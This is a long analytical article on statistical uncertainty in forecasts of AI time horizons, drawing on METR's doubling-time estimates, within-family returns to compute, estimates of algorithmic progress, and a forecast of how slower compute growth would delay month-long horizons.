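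Kwa and colleagues use a three-level bootstrap to get an interval for the doubling time. They draw task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then individual runs of each task, and redo the whole calculation. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the doubling times as the interval. For 2019 to 2025, they got a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days.

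That is surprisingly narrow, given that a single model's horizon can be uncertain by a factor of two either way. It is narrow because the errors are correlated across models. For example, a draw with unusually easy tasks lengthens every model's horizon, which raises the trend line without changing its slope much.

Kwa and colleagues resample the models to check how much the trend line depends on which ones are included, since resampling tasks does not show this. In other checks, they change the weighting or add random error to the human task times. Their central date for a 167-hour horizon is mid-2029, with an 80% interval of about two years. They attribute most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and the gap between benchmark tasks and real work, neither of which the interval includes.

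### Three doubling times from one table

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time was 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161) for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. METR gave an interval only for the 131-day estimate. The 196-day estimate also relies on old time horizons for the three earliest models, which METR did not test again.

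The choice of starting year affects the estimated doubling time more than sampling error does. Each interval extends roughly 20% either way, while the longest doubling time is 2.2 times the shortest. Kwa and colleagues had already found that OpenAI's o3 lay significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), but they put little trust in a trend fitted only to 2024 and 2025 because it included just seven frontier models.

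The measured trend also depends on the set of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days (129 to 211). The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

Errors in the human times can also change the slope of the trend if they are larger for short tasks than for long ones. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems for which annotators had estimated human completion times. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Four problems that annotators had estimated at under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 33 minutes on average. Underestimating the times for short tasks makes weaker models look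 worse than they are, so progress looks faster.

The easy stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes of human time is a reason to distrust the steepest slopes. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes on the new tasks, so the trend lines that start in 2023 and 2024 both include that stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes, November 2025) are both above it, and the horizon doubled every 113 days between them. Two noisy points aren't conclusive, but they suggest that the recent speed-up is at least partly real and that a doubling time of 89 days is somewhat too short.

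### From doubling times to dates

Kwa and colleagues use OpenAI's o1 to compare the effects of an error in the doubling time and an error in the measured horizon. A month-long horizon was eight doublings away from o1's 39 minutes, so at their assumed 218 days per doubling it would arrive 4.8 years after o1's release. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would slip by another 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half the measured one, the date would slip by only 0.6 years.

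The next table starts every trend from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, which left 5.0 doublings to 167 hours.

| Trend | Doubling time in days (95% interval) | Date of a 167-hour horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, Kwa and colleagues | 207 (166 to 240) | September 2028 (February 2028 to February 2029) |
| Since 2019, January 2026 | 196 (162 to 223, from the old tasks) | July 2028 (February to December 2028) |
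| Since 2023, January 2026 | 131 (107 to 161) | September 2027 (May 2027 to February 2028) |
| Since 2024, January 2026 | 89 (no interval) | February 2027 |

The interval from the trend since 2023 has the expected skew, with its early end four months before the central date and its late end five months after. The intervals from the two longer series are skewed the other way. Their slopes have a relative error of about 0.1, so dividing by the slope adds so little skew that other features of the resampling can outweigh it. Because these slopes are about ten standard errors from zero, Fieller's interval would also be finite.

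These ranges treat the 320-minute horizon as exact, but METR's interval for it was 170 to 729 minutes. That uncertainty alone moves the date in the third row between April 2027 and January 2028, about as much as the error in the slope does. If the two errors were independent, the combined range would run from March 2027 to April 2028. They are probably related, because overrating the newest model makes the remaining gap look smaller and the trend look steeper. That would widen the range further.

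### The March 2026 correction and the shortage of long tasks

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalized large values of β, which made every curve a little too shallow. In a later explanation of the uncertainty in its results, METR reported that the penalty had tended to lengthen the 50% horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones. Removing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

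The correction lowers recent time horizons more than early ones, so it flattens the slope. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20%, GPT-4's stayed the same, and the reduction grew steadily in between, the doubling time since 2023 would rise from 131 to about 137 days. The forecast date for a 167-hour horizon would move from September to November 2027. More than half of that delay comes from starting the forecast at a lower horizon.

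The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. The set had no task longer than 30 hours, so when a model can do most of the hard ones, little data constrains the right-hand side of its curve, and the fit depends heavily on how the model does on easy tasks. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the estimated horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the change raised the model's success rate. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had been making the curve shallower and stretching it to the right.

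A few tasks can also change the result substantially. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning problems on which the model did especially well. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

In the January set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. METR found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that look longest are probably overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Adjusting for this noise lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR considers the size of the adjustment very uncertain. METR also times only the people who succeed. Kwa and colleagues think this makes long tasks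 look shorter than they are, which would understate the newest models' time horizons.

The adjustment changes the forecast by about five months on a trend line drawn from GPT-4 (3.5 minutes, March 2023) to Opus 4.6 (February 2026). If Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon, the doubling time is 138 days and the line reaches 167 hours in July 2027. If its horizon is 7 hours 38 minutes, the doubling time is 151 days and the line reaches 167 hours in December 2027.

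A lack of hard tasks also stretches the range of dates toward the early end, whereas dividing by an uncertain return stretches it toward the late end. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little to set an upper limit. At 131 days per doubling, that interval gives dates from July 2026, which has already passed, to November 2027, with a central date of June 2027.

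### Other curves through the same points

All of this assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means that the product of compute growth and the return has stayed constant and will remain so. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested how far the data support that assumption.

Moss used a Bayesian version of item response theory, the statistics behind many school exams. His model estimates the ability of every AI system and the difficulty of every task together, and it allows two tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. He then fitted four shapes for how ability changes with time: a straight line, a quadratic that bends upward, a power law that can bend either way, and a saturating curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. They disagree about the future:

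| Shape | Month-long horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

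Moss takes the 125-year threshold for a system that can automate coding from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The choice between a straight line and a quadratic moves the central date by about ten months for the month-long horizon and by two and a half years for the 125-year one. Differences in curvature too small to detect in the existing data have a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes.

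Moss's straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1), about the same as METR's 131 days, yet his date for a month-long horizon is a year later than the one in the earlier table. He seems to use a calendar month of about 730 hours. If he meant 167 hours, his line would put the horizon at the end of 2025 below one hour, but METR had measured more than five by then. Using 167 hours would make his straight-line dates about nine months earlier.

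Moss notes that his intervals are too narrow because he treats the human times as exact. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data from 2019 onward would probably favour the straight line or a power law that bends up only slightly. Moss then refitted all four shapes to the full data and again found little difference between them, although the older models introduced a kink that no single smooth curve fits well.

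Moss and METR also disagreed about the 80% horizon. For the newest model in the data, probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss estimated 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task and 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length. METR estimated 42 minutes. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, suggested that Moss's lower figure came partly from mixing measured human times with rough estimates. On the straight line, switching between Moss's two definitions moves the forecast date for a month-long 80% horizon from February 2029 to October 2030. This 20-month gap is large for an error in level, but unlike the gap between curves, it stays the same size for the 125-year threshold.

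The saturating curve corresponds to the case in which the return falls to zero and the forecast has no latest date. An interval of 107 to 161 days cannot include that case, however many times METR resamples its tasks, because METR fits a straight line to every resample.

New evidence from late 2026 favours an upward bend, if anything. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, and its new, much longer tasks should help with the missing upper limit. The 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic also suggests an upward bend. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR measured this acceleration against the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and thinks growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

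That period is close to the one behind the 89-day trend. If the time horizon had sped up by the same factor of 1.9, it would have doubled every 47 days, and growth from Opus 4.5's horizon would have reached 167 hours by July 2026. Benjamin Todd's estimate for the strongest models is 30 to 40 hours, about two doublings lower. So the gains on Anthropic's index evidently did not carry over to the time horizon at the same rate, at least not on top of the fastest trend.

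### What the trend line can and cannot answer

This method avoids separate errors in compute growth and in the return. Kwa and colleagues cite estimates that training compute doubles every 6 to 10 months. If the horizon doubles every 207 days, the total return is between 0.9 and 1.5, but a forecaster who extends the trend line doesn't need to know which value is right. The log error of the slope is about 0.1, compared with 0.36 in the earlier example, where the forecaster estimated compute growth and the return independently.

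Because the trend line does not separate out compute, it cannot be used to predict what happens if compute growth changes. Kwa and colleagues doubt that developers can keep multiplying compute as they have since 2019. They expect the limits to slow the trend somewhat, with better algorithms making up part of the difference. How much it slows depends on how much of the trend comes from compute growth.

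Suppose compute growth had halved when Claude Opus 4.5 came out, and the time horizon had been doubling every 131 days until then. If algorithmic progress slows in step with compute, the time horizon reaches 167 hours in June 2029 instead of September 2027. If algorithmic progress keeps its old pace, the date is May 2028, using the growth rates from the first worked example. Whitfill and colleagues built their forecast to estimate how much a compute slowdown would delay such dates.

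Adding more points to METR's chart would not isolate compute's contribution to the trend as long as compute, algorithms and spending all keep growing together at a steady pace. Researchers need comparisons in which compute varies and the training methods do not, like the model families behind Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 0.454.

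## Measuring the return inside model families, and the algorithmic progress inferred from it

Researchers measure the fixed-algorithm return by comparing models that use the same algorithms and data but differ in size. The large models use many times more compute than the small ones, so the slope of a line through them mostly reflects the effect of compute.

Two groups of researchers published slopes of this kind in late 2025. Both then used the slope to infer how fast algorithms improve, and both got very wide ranges. (Worked numbers and conversions without a named source are again own calculations.)

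### What biases the slope

Fitting one line through every model with a known amount of compute would use far more data points, but the line would be too steep. Larger models tend to be newer, so they also benefit from better algorithms and cleaner data, and a simple regression attributes all of the improvement to compute.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured the return to compute both across all models and within model families. The group, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model, much as a chess rating combines many games. The first version of GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Across all models with a compute estimate, the score rose by 0.22 each time training compute grew by a factor of e, or about 2.7 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.24). Within families that shared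 a recipe, it rose by an average of 0.168. If the family figure is right, the figure for all models overstates the return to compute by about 31%.

This matters for research that relies on the steeper line. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a better model must raise research productivity before AI progress can speed up without growth in other inputs. The estimate, 15% for each point on Epoch's capabilities index, comes partly from dividing by the paper's own slope across all models. If that slope is also 31% too steep, the threshold is about 20%.

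Attenuation from errors in the compute figures has the opposite effect, flattening the line. This should matter less within an open family, whose developer publishes the number of parameters and the amount of training data, than among closed models, whose compute outsiders have to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues call the estimates for models since 2024 uncertain. A line through all models therefore has two biases of unknown size that partly offset each other.

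Distillation can bias the slope even within a family. A developer distils a model by training it on a larger model's output, so the small model gains ability from compute that isn't counted in its own total. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of the compute. Small distilled models sit too high on the chart for their compute, which flattens the line and makes the return look too low.

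The two groups disagree about whether distillation affects Qwen 2.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Whitfill and colleagues chose it for their estimate because they saw little distillation in it. Ho and colleagues left it out of their main analysis when they removed distilled models, though they admit that public information often doesn't show whether a model was distilled. If Ho and colleagues are right about Qwen, the return of 0.454 is probably too low.

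### One slope through Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

Whitfill and colleagues fitted their slope to 30 points, each pairing one model from Qwen 2.5 or Meta's Llama 3.1 with one benchmark. For Qwen, they converted benchmark scores into estimated time horizons. For Llama, they ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR does for its published results. They gave each combination of family and benchmark its own intercept but fitted a single slope to all of them. That slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after allowing for the intercepts (R² = 0.906).

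The line flattened somewhat at the top. Whitfill and colleagues suspect this is because Meta trained the Llama versions with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters on the same text, so the larger models had more parameters but no more data. Developers of the leading models in METR's sample probably kept the ratio of parameters to data closer to constant. Whitfill and colleagues therefore used a formula from Chinchilla, an earlier study of scaling, to calculate the least compute that could have trained an equally good model with the best balance of parameters and data. When they plotted the horizons against this adjusted compute, R² rose to 0.949. The 0.454 is the slope of this second line.

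The points still curved slightly. A formula with one more parameter raised R² to 0.972, and on that curve the return falls as compute grows. The data cover about four orders of magnitude of compute, so 0.454 may be an average that is too high for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues call this weak evidence and use the curve only to check their forecasts under slower compute growth.

A high R² can make the slope look more certain than it is. The 30 points come from only two recipes, and several can share the same model, so they are not independent. If they were, the slope would have a relative error of about 5%. Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this dependence with a clustered standard error, which treats points in the same group as related. They do not publish its size, but their interval for algorithmic progress implies a relative error of roughly 20%. Even that may be too small,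 because clustered standard errors tend to be too low when there are few groups.

### From the return to algorithmic progress

Write y, c and a for the yearly growth of the time horizon, training compute and algorithmic efficiency, all in natural logarithms. Whitfill and colleagues solve their growth equation, now y = r(c + a), for a:

$$a = \frac{y}{r} - c$$

Whitfill and colleagues took y from METR's data and c from Epoch's compute estimates for the non-Chinese models in those data. The result was 1.265 log points a year, or the 3.5× a year used in the earlier worked examples. The 95% interval is 0.667 to 3.614 log points, or 1.9× to 37× a year.

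They simulated the interval by pairing each of 10,000 resamples of METR's data with a return drawn from a normal distribution around the clustered estimate. They then calculated a for each pair and took the middle 95% of the results.

The upper arm of the interval is 2.35 log points long and the lower arm only 0.60, about a quarter as long. Much of this comes from dividing by r. Suppose compute grows 5× a year (c = 1.61) and y is 1.30:

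| Return | y/r | Algorithmic progress, in log points | As a yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.20 | 3.59 | 36× |
| 0.454 | 2.86 | 1.25 | 3.5× |
| 0.57 | 2.28 | 0.67 | 2.0× |
| 0.66 | 1.97 | 0.36 | 1.4× |

The returns 0.25 and 0.66 are equally far from 0.454, but the lower one adds 2.3 log points and the higher one removes only 0.9. Subtracting c does not change either amount.

However, dividing by r cannot explain the whole asymmetry. It makes the upper arm of the interval four times as long as the lower only if the relative error of the return is about 0.3, and the interval would then run from about 0.2 to 5.4, much wider than the published one. A relative error of about 0.2, which gives a ratio of 2.3, fits the published limits better, provided that horizon growth in the typical resample is about a tenth faster than the point estimate. METR's resamples do tend to show faster growth,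 as the skewed interval for the 207-day doubling time showed. The point estimate of 1.265 would then be below the middle of the simulated values, which partly explains why the lower arm looks short. This is a reconstruction, and other combinations of errors could produce the same limits.

The interval also does not cover the possibility that Llama and Qwen are unlike the leading models. Whitfill and colleagues warn about this themselves.

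### Three LLaMA families and a range from 1× to 50×

Ho and colleagues used their capability score instead of the time horizon. They wrote the score as k × ln(compute) + b, where k is the slope within a family and b measures the quality of the recipe. They estimated k from each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, four models per generation, and used each estimate to calculate b for the most capable models over time. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

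| Family | Slope k | Yearly rise in b (95% interval) | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5× (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4× (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20× (7 to 50) |

With the average slope, the gain is about 6× a year. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1× to 50×, from the lowest limit in the table to the highest.

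The intervals in the table leave out uncertainty in the slope. Ho and colleagues derived them from the standard error of the trend in b over time, and holding the slope fixed at 0.18 gives similar values. For LLaMA, dividing the limits of 0.12 and 0.48 by 0.18 and exponentiating gives gains of 1.9× and 14×, which round to the published 2× and 10× at one significant figure. The same calculation gives 1.3× and 10.5× for LLaMA 2, and 7× and 59× for LLaMA 3.1. The small difference between 59× and the published limit of 50× comes from rounding in the slope.

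This is the zero-variance method that Franz warned about, and here it omits the largest error. Ho and colleagues also estimated progress from the models with the best recipes at each date, rather than the most capable models, and the three intervals were 6× to 10×, 3× to 6× and 20× to 40×. All three describe the same quantity, but the last does not overlap with either of the others.

A line fitted to four points rarely gives a precise slope. If a line with a slope of 0.18 explained 99% of the variation among four models, the slope would have a standard error of 7% of its value. But four points leave only two degrees of freedom, so the 95% range would extend 4.3 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, from 0.125 to 0.235. A different slope also changes the trend in b. The three rows of the table fit a score that rises 0.61 units a year while compute grows 1.75 log points (5.8×), so this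 range of slopes would put the efficiency gain between 2.3× and 23× a year. That range doesn't include error in the trend itself.

Ho and colleagues recognise that the slope is the main source of uncertainty. They are most suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure because it implies much faster progress than earlier work found, but they know of no distillation in the family that would explain it, so they kept it. Dropping it would have narrowed the range to between 1× and 10×.

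They also tried to avoid using the slope by looking for later models that reached a similar score with less compute. The gains ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. Each estimate rests on a few models, so unusual pairs can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times.

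### The October 2028 forecast

Ho and colleagues also extended the trend in the scores of the best models, which had risen by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). They projected a score of about 4.4 by October 2028. To express this as a time horizon, they fitted a conversion to the models METR had tested, with an R² of 0.85:

$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{3.69 \times \text{score} - 4.58}$$

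Their forecast is a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

Starting from GPT-5's score of 2.65, adding three years at 0.45 or 0.67 units a year, and applying the conversion gives both limits, but only if a week has 168 hours. That is almost the same as METR's working month of 167 hours, so the interval means 2.6 to 30 months of full-time work. A reader who assumed 40-hour weeks would underestimate the horizon by a factor of about four.

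For the central forecast, the same calculation gives about 8 weeks from a trend of 0.55, or about 11 from a score of 4.4, rather than the published 17. The published figure is close to the midpoint of the interval, 16.3 weeks, and may have come from it. That midpoint is well above the central forecast because the horizon grows exponentially.

The interval includes only the error in the yearly trend. It treats the conversion and GPT-5's score as exact. If the coefficient of 3.69 were 10% higher or lower and the curve still passed through GPT-5, the horizon in October 2028 would change by a factor of 1.8. The interval also assumes a constant trend, although Ho and colleagues found signs that progress had accelerated. Their test for a break put one in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after it. The faster rate is above the upper end of their own interval, and it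 would give about 37 weeks. (In simulated data without any acceleration, the test raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, so the break is not certain.)

The slope k has no role in this forecast. Like METR's trend line, it runs directly from past dates to future ones.

### When the return cancels

A forecast that separates compute from algorithms can lose its dependence on the return too. Suppose a forecaster infers a from past data with a return r, and then uses a and r to project the horizon with compute growing at a new rate c′. The projected growth of the horizon is

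$$r(c' + a) = r\left(c' + \frac{y}{r} - c\right) = y + r(c' - c)$$

If compute keeps growing at the old rate, c′ equals c and the last term is zero, so the projected date doesn't depend on the return, only on the past growth of the horizon and the doublings remaining. This is why growth of 3.5× a year reproduced the observed trend in the first worked example.

The return affects the forecast once compute growth changes, and it matters more when the change is larger. If y = 1.30 and compute growth falls by half from 1.61 log points a year, the horizon doubles every 7.9 months with a return of 0.3 and every 10.2 months with a return of 0.6, compared with the 8.9 months calculated earlier for 0.454. When compute growth slows, a higher return means a later date, because more of the past growth must have come from compute.

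This cancellation does not occur if the forecaster takes algorithmic progress from another source. The next table uses numbers from Ho and colleagues to show how much this matters. In their conversion, the horizon's logarithm rises by 3.69 for each unit of score, so a slope of k gives a return of 3.69 × k. The table assumes that compute grows 5× a year. It compares a fixed outside estimate of 3× a year for algorithmic progress with the rate inferred from each family's own slope (Δb/k).

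| Family | Return | Doubling time with algorithms at 3× a year | Eight doublings | Doubling time with the family's own inferred rate | Eight doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.66 | 4.6 months | 37 months | 3.8 months | 31 months |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.74 | 4.2 months | 33 months | 3.9 months | 31 months |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.44 | 6.9 months | 56 months | 3.8 months | 30 months |

With the outside figure of 3× a year for algorithmic progress, the choice between LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 moves the date by 22 months over eight doublings. With the inferred rates, the same choice moves it by less than one month, even though those rates range from 4× to 20× a year or more. The inferred rates give shorter doubling times because the capability score has risen faster than algorithmic progress of 3× a year can explain.

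The return cancels only if the forecaster uses the same value to infer algorithmic progress and to project the horizon. If the values differ, the horizon's growth rate is multiplied by the return used for projection divided by the one used for inference. For example, someone might combine the 3.5× a year from Whitfill and colleagues, which depends on their return of 0.454, with a return of 0.74 from LLaMA 2. The doubling time would then fall from 6.4 months to 3.9, though neither source implies one that short.

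A simulation has the same problem if it draws algorithmic progress from the published interval independently of the return, because low returns go with fast algorithmic progress in the 10,000 draws of Whitfill and colleagues. If the return and the growth of effective compute have independent log errors of 0.2 each, the 95% range of the wait is a factor of 1.7 either way. If the two errors cancel, only the error in the trend is left. For METR's 207-day estimate, that log error is about 0.1, which gives a 95% range of a factor of 1.2 either way.

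### Algorithmic progress from outside sources

A forecaster might still prefer an outside figure, since an inferred one adds no information about the trend. Ho's survey for Epoch AI found published estimates from 1.1× to 300× a year for the first stage of training, before fine-tuning. His best guess for all of training was 10×, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. He also reports Whitfill's objection that one of Ho's earlier papers assumed every company had equally good methods at any given time. Correcting this might make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

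Some sources agree more closely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that put progress at about 3× to 4× a year: an estimate from Epoch, a guess by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and a study of prices. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives 16× to 60×, based on the models that have reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. Gundlach's estimate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is lower, at about 1.6× a year when data and model size stay the same.

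These numbers do not all measure the same thing. MIRI's figure measures progress in matching a level of ability that another model may already have reached, which is easier than reaching it first. Gundlach's figure excludes better data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the gains. The next table shows what each figure implies if compute grows 5× a year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Horizon doubling time with a return of 0.454 | Return needed to match METR's trend since 2023 (131 days) |
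|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (Gundlach) | 8.8 months | 0.93 |
| 3× (the common earlier estimate) | 6.8 months | 0.71 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 4.7 months | 0.49 |
| 16× (MIRI, low) | 4.2 months | 0.44 |
| 60× (MIRI, high) | 3.2 months | 0.34 |

Over eight doublings, the second column gives waits from 2.1 to 5.9 years for the same measured return. The third column can rule out pairs of inputs that do not reproduce the observed trend, but it cannot identify the right pair. A return of 0.71 with algorithmic progress of 3× a year fits the trend exactly as well as a return of 0.49 with progress of 10× a year, and the within-family slopes are compatible with both.

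All of these calculations assume that better algorithms help equally at every scale, so that the return to algorithmic efficiency is the same as the return to compute, but there is some evidence against this. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing a modern transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called an LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to match the LSTM at 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate from the same research that algorithms improve about 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the scale of leading models. The second figure is an extrapolation over about five orders of magnitude, because the experiments used far less compute than those models.

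If the effect is real, new recipes make the line steeper as well as higher, and part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from using more compute with a few good ideas. That part would shrink if compute growth slowed. A forecaster who inferred the rate of algorithmic progress while compute was growing fast, and assumed it would stay constant, would then forecast too early a date for reaching the threshold.

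## The November 2025 forecast of time horizons under slower compute growth

In November 2025 Whitfill and colleagues published a forecast that assumes algorithms improve only as fast as research compute allows, so algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does. They applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans and projected that a one-month time horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

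They gave these dates without a range, although several inputs are uncertain enough to move them by years. (Worked numbers, reconstructions and intervals without a named source are again own calculations.)

### How algorithms follow compute in the model

The time horizon is a smooth function of effective compute, AC. The efficiency of algorithms, A, follows a standard equation from the economics of research:

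$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

E is research compute. The exponent λ sets how much extra compute speeds up research, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If A grows too fast, A^β outruns E^λ and the growth rate falls. If A grows too slowly, the growth rate rises. It settles where the two keep pace:

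$$\frac{d\log A}{dt} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\frac{d\log E}{dt}$$

This is the constant multiple of about 0.95 used in the total return. If training and research compute keep the same shares of the total, the horizon grows at a fixed multiple of the growth of total compute. Whitfill and colleagues point out that OpenAI's compute and horizon both grew at steady rates until 2025. In their model this requires a constant fixed-algorithm return, which makes the horizon a power of effective compute. Assuming that this continues after 2025,

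$$\text{future horizon growth} = \frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}} \times \text{future compute growth}$$

The fraction is the total return, measured directly from OpenAI's history, so the forecast doesn't need the 0.454 or the 0.95. If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth.

The model does not include research labour as an input, so it excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues say the forecast applies only until such a process begins.

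### Which compute errors cancel

Whitfill and colleagues estimated past compute growth by converting OpenAI's spending, taken from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, into operations. They had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how heavily it used them. To project future growth, they used OpenAI's planned spending and assumed that operations per dollar would keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate.

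Let s be past growth in spending, s′ planned growth, and q the yearly improvement in operations per dollar, all in natural logarithms. The forecast multiplies past horizon growth by

$$\frac{s' + q}{s + q}$$

If spending keeps growing at its old pace, the ratio is 1 for any value of q, and the forecast reproduces the horizon trend. A constant error in measured compute growth affects the forecast only if spending departs from that pace.

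For example, suppose spending grew 2.4× a year and will grow 1.07× a year, while operations per dollar improve 1.4× a year. Compute growth then drops from 3.4× to 1.5× a year, so compute doubles a third as often as before. If operations per dollar really improve only 1.25× a year, compute doubles 0.26 times as often as before, and each doubling of the horizon takes 26% longer than forecast. An error in this rate matters most when spending is nearly flat, because improvements in operations per dollar then supply most of the remaining growth.

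### The published delays

The compute projection stays close to the old pace until about 2028 and then slows. After 2030, Whitfill and colleagues hold growth at the 2029–2030 rate. At 50% success, a one-week horizon is delayed by two years and a one-month horizon by four. At 80% success, the one-month horizon is delayed by seven years. More distant thresholds are delayed longer because more of the remaining doublings fall in the slow period.

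A simple path reproduces all three delays to the nearest year. The horizon doubles every 207 days until autumn 2027, then a third as fast, every 20 months. On this path, it reaches 167 hours in August 2033 instead of September 2029, and the one-week horizon arrives 1.6 years late. The 80% horizon is delayed by seven years if it runs 2.7 doublings behind the 50% horizon, which is close to the gap METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5.

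The formula also assumes that algorithmic progress slows as soon as compute growth does. Whitfill and colleagues argue that the adjustment has a half-life of months while compute grows quickly, and only slightly longer during a slowdown. In their equation, the half-life is ln 2 divided by the product of λ and the growth rate of research compute. With λ = 1, that is 7 months at the old growth rate and 20 months at a third of that rate. During the adjustment, algorithms improve faster than the formula predicts, which would bring the 2033 date forward by about a year. A smaller λ would bring it forward further.

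Developers could also gain some time, once, by shifting compute from research to training. If OpenAI raised training's share of its combined research and training compute from a tenth to half, the time horizon in this model would gain about 0.7 doublings, even after accounting for the reduced research compute. That equals a little over a year of progress in the slow period.

### An interval for the 2033 date

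The reconstructed path lets us put a range on the 2033 date. Each row of the next table changes one input and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input | Range | One-month horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon doubling time before the slowdown | 166 to 240 days | spring 2031 to mid-2035 |
| Horizon at the end of 2025 | half to twice the central value | late 2031 to spring 2035 |
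| Yearly compute growth after autumn 2027 | 1.25× to 2.1× | early 2031 to spring 2038 |
| Yearly gain in operations per dollar | 1.25× to 1.57× | late 2032 to early 2035 |
| All four, if independent | | mid-2030 to mid-2040 |

The first range is METR's 95% interval for the long-run trend, and the second is its usual error for a single horizon. The other two ranges are judgements. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for a systematic error in human completion times suggests that the second range may be slightly too narrow.

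The slow period lasts 5.8 years in the central case. The four ranges imply log errors of 0.20, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.10 in its length. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.40, and twice that error is a factor of 2.2 either way. The range therefore runs from about three years before the central date to seven years after it.

If future compute growth were known exactly, the range would narrow to early 2031 through mid-2037. Uncertainty about the fixed-algorithm return does not widen this interval, because the model measures the total return as a ratio and assumes it stays constant.

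### Slower compute and falling returns together

Whitfill and colleagues also tested what happens if the total return declines. They used the curved fit from their measurements within model families:

$$\log Y = \text{constant} + b\,\frac{X^{\rho} - 1}{\rho}$$

where X is training compute. The return is now bX^ρ. When ρ is close to zero this is the original straight line, and when ρ is negative the return falls as compute grows. Their estimate of ρ was negative, and the delay for a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. They conclude that the delays in the main forecast are a lower bound if returns are falling.

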